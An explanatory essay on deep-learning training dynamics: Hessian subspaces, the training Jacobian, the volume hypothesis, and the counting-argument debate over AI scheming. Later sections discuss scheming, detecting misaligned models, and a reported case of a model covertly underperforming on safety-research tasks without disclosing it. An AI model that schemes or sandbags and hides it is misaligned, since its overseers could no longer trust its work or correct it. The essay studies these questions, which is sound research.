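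In research on the Hessian, "bulk" refers to a different subspace, and the results appear to be opposite. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied the loss curvature of image classifiers during training. They split parameter space into two subspaces. The top subspace is spanned by the k eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes (ten for digits). The Hessian bulk is its complement.

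After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient lay in the top subspace in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18. This subspace also changed slowly, though individual eigenvectors within it sometimes rotated quickly. A small gradient descent step reduces the loss by about η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. If almost all of g lies in the top subspace, a step using only that part should reduce the loss by almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in those few directions.

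Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this suggestion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks normally until the gradient was well aligned with the top subspace, then removed one part of each subsequent update. When they kept only the part in the top subspace, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they kept only the part in the Hessian bulk, training worked as well as ordinary SGD, even though this discarded most of every update. The effect appeared before the last stage of training, since they made the switch at about 53% training accuracy for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images and 69% for a transformer on a language task.

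The reason is that a large gradient does not always mean useful progress. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow valley,

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²),

where x runs across the valley and y along its floor. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely across the valley. Yet moving all the way to x = 0 would lower the loss only from 0.175 to 0.125. To go lower, y has to change. Noise from small batches keeps pushing the parameters up the valley walls, and the large gradient mostly pulls them back.

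When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the full dataset, the alignment with the top subspace disappeared almost immediately, and it returned when they switched back. At high learning rates, the alignment can occur without batch noise because the steps overshoot and oscillate, but the part of the update in the top subspace still does not lower the loss.

Adding a third coordinate z that does not affect the loss shows how the two bulks differ. The table gives the result of 20,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rate Song and colleagues used for the valley. The top subspace here has one dimension.

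| Direction | Curvature | Singular value of the training Jacobian | In the Hessian bulk? | In the training Jacobian's bulk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, across the valley | 1,000 | practically 0 | No | No |
| y, along the floor | 1 | 0.135 | Yes | No |
| z, no effect on the loss | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The Hessian bulk includes every direction except the steepest ones, so it contains both y, where training makes slow progress, and z, where it makes none. The training Jacobian separates the two because it accumulates the effect of curvature over the whole run. A curvature of 1 is tiny compared with 1,000, but over 20,000 steps it removes 86% of an initial difference.

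In the digits network, the Hessian bulk would have 4,800 of the 4,810 dimensions. If the training Jacobian's bulk has 3,000 dimensions, at least 2,990 of them must lie inside the Hessian bulk. That leaves roughly 1,800 other dimensions of the Hessian bulk in which the network can learn, so training can succeed within the Hessian bulk and still fail within the training Jacobian's bulk.

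## What the result says about the biases of gradient descent

Belrose and Scherlis hypothesize at the end of their preprint that the architecture and the input data together select a fairly small "active" subspace in which training happens. If so, the structure of the training Jacobian could help explain inductive bias, which is whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

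The active subspace limits what a network can learn. For example, the digits network can never learn through SGD to use a pixel that is blank in every training image. But the active subspace alone can't explain the main puzzle, which is why networks trained on true labels generalize to new images instead of just memorizing the training images. With shuffled labels the network could only memorize, yet its bulk was much like that of a normal run, so roughly the same active directions are used for both memorizing and generalizing. There are about 1,800 of these directions and only 1,797 images in the whole dataset, so they probably leave room for networks that fit the true labels but fail on new digits. Something else must explain why training doesn't find those networks.

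Training leaves the parameters near their random starting values along the bulk, so part of the network's behaviour on inputs far from the training data, such as inverted digits and white noise, comes from the random seed. Two networks could agree on every ordinary digit and disagree on an inverted one only because they had different seeds. Belrose and Scherlis didn't compare predictions across seeds, which would be an easy way to measure how much of the behaviour depends on the seed.

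### How training changes probability density

Perhaps training finds generalizing solutions because they take up more of parameter space. The training Jacobian bears on this idea because it describes how training redistributes probability. A random initialization has a probability density over parameter space. If training stretches a small region to twice its volume, the same probability covers twice the space and the density halves. In general,

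density at f(θ₀) = density at θ₀ / |det J(θ₀)|,

where |det J| is the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant and equals the product of all its singular values. If several starting points lead to the same final network, their contributions add up.

If the bulk singular values were all exactly one, they would have no effect on the determinant. The measured values are only close to one, and small deviations accumulate. If all 3,000 bulk singular values were 1.001, they would multiply the determinant by about 20. This is negligible next to the effect of 500 chaotic directions with singular values of ten, which would multiply it by 10⁵⁰⁰.

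In this invented example, training can end in region A, where networks generalize, or in region B, where they don't. Parameter space has three dimensions, the starting density is the same everywhere, and the Jacobian is the same for all runs that end in a given region.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of J | 4, 1, 0.1 | 2, 1, 0.05 |
| Determinant of J | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Density after training, relative to before | 2.5 | 10 |
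| Volume of the region | 10 | 1 |
| Relative probability of ending there | 25 | 10 |

Training concentrates probability four times as strongly in B, but A has ten times the volume, so training ends in A 2.5 times as often. Adding a thousand bulk directions would not change the densities, but it could change the volumes if the regions extended different distances along those directions.

### The volume hypothesis

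The month after the Jacobian preprint, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) discussed the volume hypothesis in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The hypothesis is that networks generalize mainly because well-generalizing solutions fill more of parameter space. One piece of evidence they cite is that "Guess & Check", which draws random parameters until the training loss is low enough, generalizes about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks.

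In the strong version of the hypothesis, training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, whose density is proportional to ρ(θ)exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is a prior density based on the initialization and L is the loss. Two networks with equal loss and equal prior density would be equally likely, and generalization would come entirely from the architecture, which determines how much parameter space each function occupies.

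Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. They show why it fails within a single valley of constant curvature, where gradient descent narrows the spread of final parameters exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.1 and the initial spreads are equal, then after training time 5 the spread along the steep direction is 1/90 of the spread along the shallow one. In a Bayesian posterior, that ratio would be at least about 1/3.2, however much weight the posterior gave to the loss.

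The strong version does hold along exactly inert directions, because the data leave the prior unchanged there and SGD keeps the initial values, which are random draws from that prior. The departures come from directions along which training changes the parameters.

Scherlis and Belrose find two weaker versions more reasonable. In the basin version, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around it, even if training distributes the final networks unevenly within that neighbourhood. The other version compares two low-loss regions A and B:

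log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [d(A)/d(B)].

P is the probability that training ends in a region, μ₀ is the probability that a random initialization already lies there, and d is the average factor by which training has changed the density there. The hypothesis is that the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end of training. In the invented example, using base-ten logarithms, the volume term is 1 and the density term is −0.6, so volume determines the outcome.

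To measure volume, Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and move its parameters in a random direction until its predictions have changed by a set amount, normally an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The distance moved is the radius in that direction, and they repeat the measurement in many directions. In N dimensions, volume depends on the average of the radius to the power N, so rare directions with long radii contribute most of the volume. For the digits network, which has 4,810 parameters, a radius 1% longer than another adds about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much to the average. A small random sample almost always misses the longest radii and can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude.

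They reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimizer already collects, and correcting for the uneven sampling. They also weight the volume by the initialization distribution, because inert directions would otherwise make it infinite. Their example of inert directions is the weights from several pixels that are always blank in the held-out digits. This supports the explanation that blank pixels account for much of the nullspace.

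For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves like the trained one is about one in 10^(360 million). That is nearly 12 zeros, or 39 bits, per parameter, which is more than the 16 or 32 bits computers normally use to store one. The estimate may therefore be far too low, though weights that have grown well beyond their initial range would also reduce the true probability. The method is very unlikely to overestimate the probability by much, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how much it underestimates it.

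They also trained two versions of a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR-10, a normal one and a "poisoned" one with an extra loss term that rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the ordinary training data but generalized worse. By the end, it had a smaller local volume than the normal network, even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images. Its volume had been larger for much of the run, but fell below the normal network's at about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's validation loss and its loss on the poison set diverged strongly.

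This result fits the volume hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The poisoned network was trained with a different loss function, so the comparison shows that a badly generalizing solution can occupy less space, but not that ordinary SGD avoids such solutions because they occupy less space. Scherlis and Belrose say more research is needed to confirm or refute any specific version of the hypothesis.

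Belrose and Scherlis propose a more direct test using the training Jacobian. It would estimate the total probability of the initializations that lead to a final network's behaviour, rather than the volume around that network. This total is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. To a linear approximation, calculating it means dividing the final region's volume by |det J|.

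Several obstacles arise even for small networks. The linear approximation holds only for small changes along the most chaotic direction, and separate groups of starting points may lead to the same behaviour. The determinant is also very sensitive to the smallest singular values. If training shrinks a difference by a factor of e⁵⁰, that direction alone raises the density by almost 22 orders of magnitude, but ordinary rounding errors would obscure such a small singular value.

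### Counting arguments for scheming

Belrose had already argued about inductive bias in the debate over scheming, the AI safety term for an AI system behaving well in training because doing so serves some hidden longer-term goal. In a report, the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting scheming. Many different goals would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things equal, training should produce one.

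In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer counting arguments with a parody about overfitting. A network that generalizes must implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so training should produce one.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^(430 million) functions answer all the training problems correctly. A function picked uniformly at random from this set would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right, but real networks generalize on this task. Wider networks can represent more functions, yet they usually generalize better.

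Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possible outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Any event gets a probability of one half if the options are "it happens" and "it doesn't". They add that even if indifference were legitimate for causally fundamental things, goals would not qualify, because attributing a goal to an AI system just summarizes patterns in its behaviour.

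Belrose and Pope also say that the known inductive biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Belrose traces this preference to the distribution over functions that random initialization produces. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

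That number implies much more confidence than the evidence justifies. A language model can change its answer completely when one word in the prompt changes, so training can overcome a preference for smooth functions when a less smooth function fits the data better. And models that reason in writing can carry out long chains of steps over multiple passes through the network.

Carlsmith replied that a looser version of the argument still holds. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, and we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should guess that he ate Chinese. Learning that he also went golfing, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much. Similarly, SGD's avoidance of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if the bias behind it also disfavours schemers. If that bias is towards simplicity, it matters whether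 schemers are simple. Carlsmith thought direct evidence about SGD's biases would matter more than the merits of the principle of indifference, and noted that some arguments for scheming depend on the path training takes rather than on this kind of counting.

Belrose and Pope had already parodied the looser version too, pointing out that there are "lots of ways" to overfit, yet networks mostly don't. Another commenter objected that this is partly due to human effort, since developers who see a model generalize badly change the data and try again.

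### What to count

The most damaging objection came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who argued that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or parameter settings that implement them. A simple function has many implementations because it leaves many details free, so counting implementations predicts generalization. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, similarly argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free.

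This is close to the volume hypothesis, which also explains generalization by how much of parameter space each function fills. Belrose has attributed generalization to symmetries in the map from parameters to functions, which let many parameter settings produce the same function. In reply to critics, Belrose allowed that "lots of ways" could mean a large measure of networks, which would make the claim empirical. The volume hypothesis doesn't need the principle of indifference, because its measure comes from the distribution engineers use to initialize networks. But the hypothesis means that the failure of the addition parody can't rule out every counting argument for scheming, and the dispute is then over which space to count in and how to weight it.

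Whether schemers or honest networks are more common would depend on how many parameters each must fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network consists of 20 on-off switches. To get a perfect training score honestly, it must fix 12 of them, and the other 8 are free, which gives 2⁸ = 256 settings. A schemer needs 10 switches for its planning machinery and uses the other 10 to store its goal. Any goal will do, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scheming settings, four times as many. If the machinery takes 14 switches instead, there are only 2⁶ = 64 scheming settings, and honest networks are four times as common, even though there are still 64 scheming goals and only one honest goal.

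The argument therefore depends on whether the machinery for scheming takes up more of the network than a precise honest goal does, not just on how many goals are possible. Carlsmith suspects that the extra thinking scheming requires matters more than the simplicity of its goals. Byrnes replies that a powerful AI system would already have most of the necessary abilities, so needing them should not count against scheming. Nobody has measured the relevant volumes of parameter space for advanced models, and Hubinger agreed that parameter space is not yet understood well enough to do so. Even with good measurements, we would still need the density term, because SGD may not sample low-loss regions in proportion to their volume.

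Belrose does not appear to have linked the training Jacobian to scheming in any published text, and neither the Jacobian preprint nor the volume paper cites the post with Pope. The nearest connection is in the volume paper's conclusion, where Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimators could eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. EleutherAI later tried using local volume to detect misaligned models on the POSER benchmark. According to PulseAugur's *EleutherAI finds local volume measurement ineffective for detecting model misalignment*, an AI-written summary, local volume was not competitive with POSER's own method, which perturbs a model's activations instead of its weights.

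Evidence about covert behaviour now comes from large models. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt framed the work as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose the weaker work. Experiments on a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters cannot settle whether such behaviour amounts to scheming or what in training causes it.
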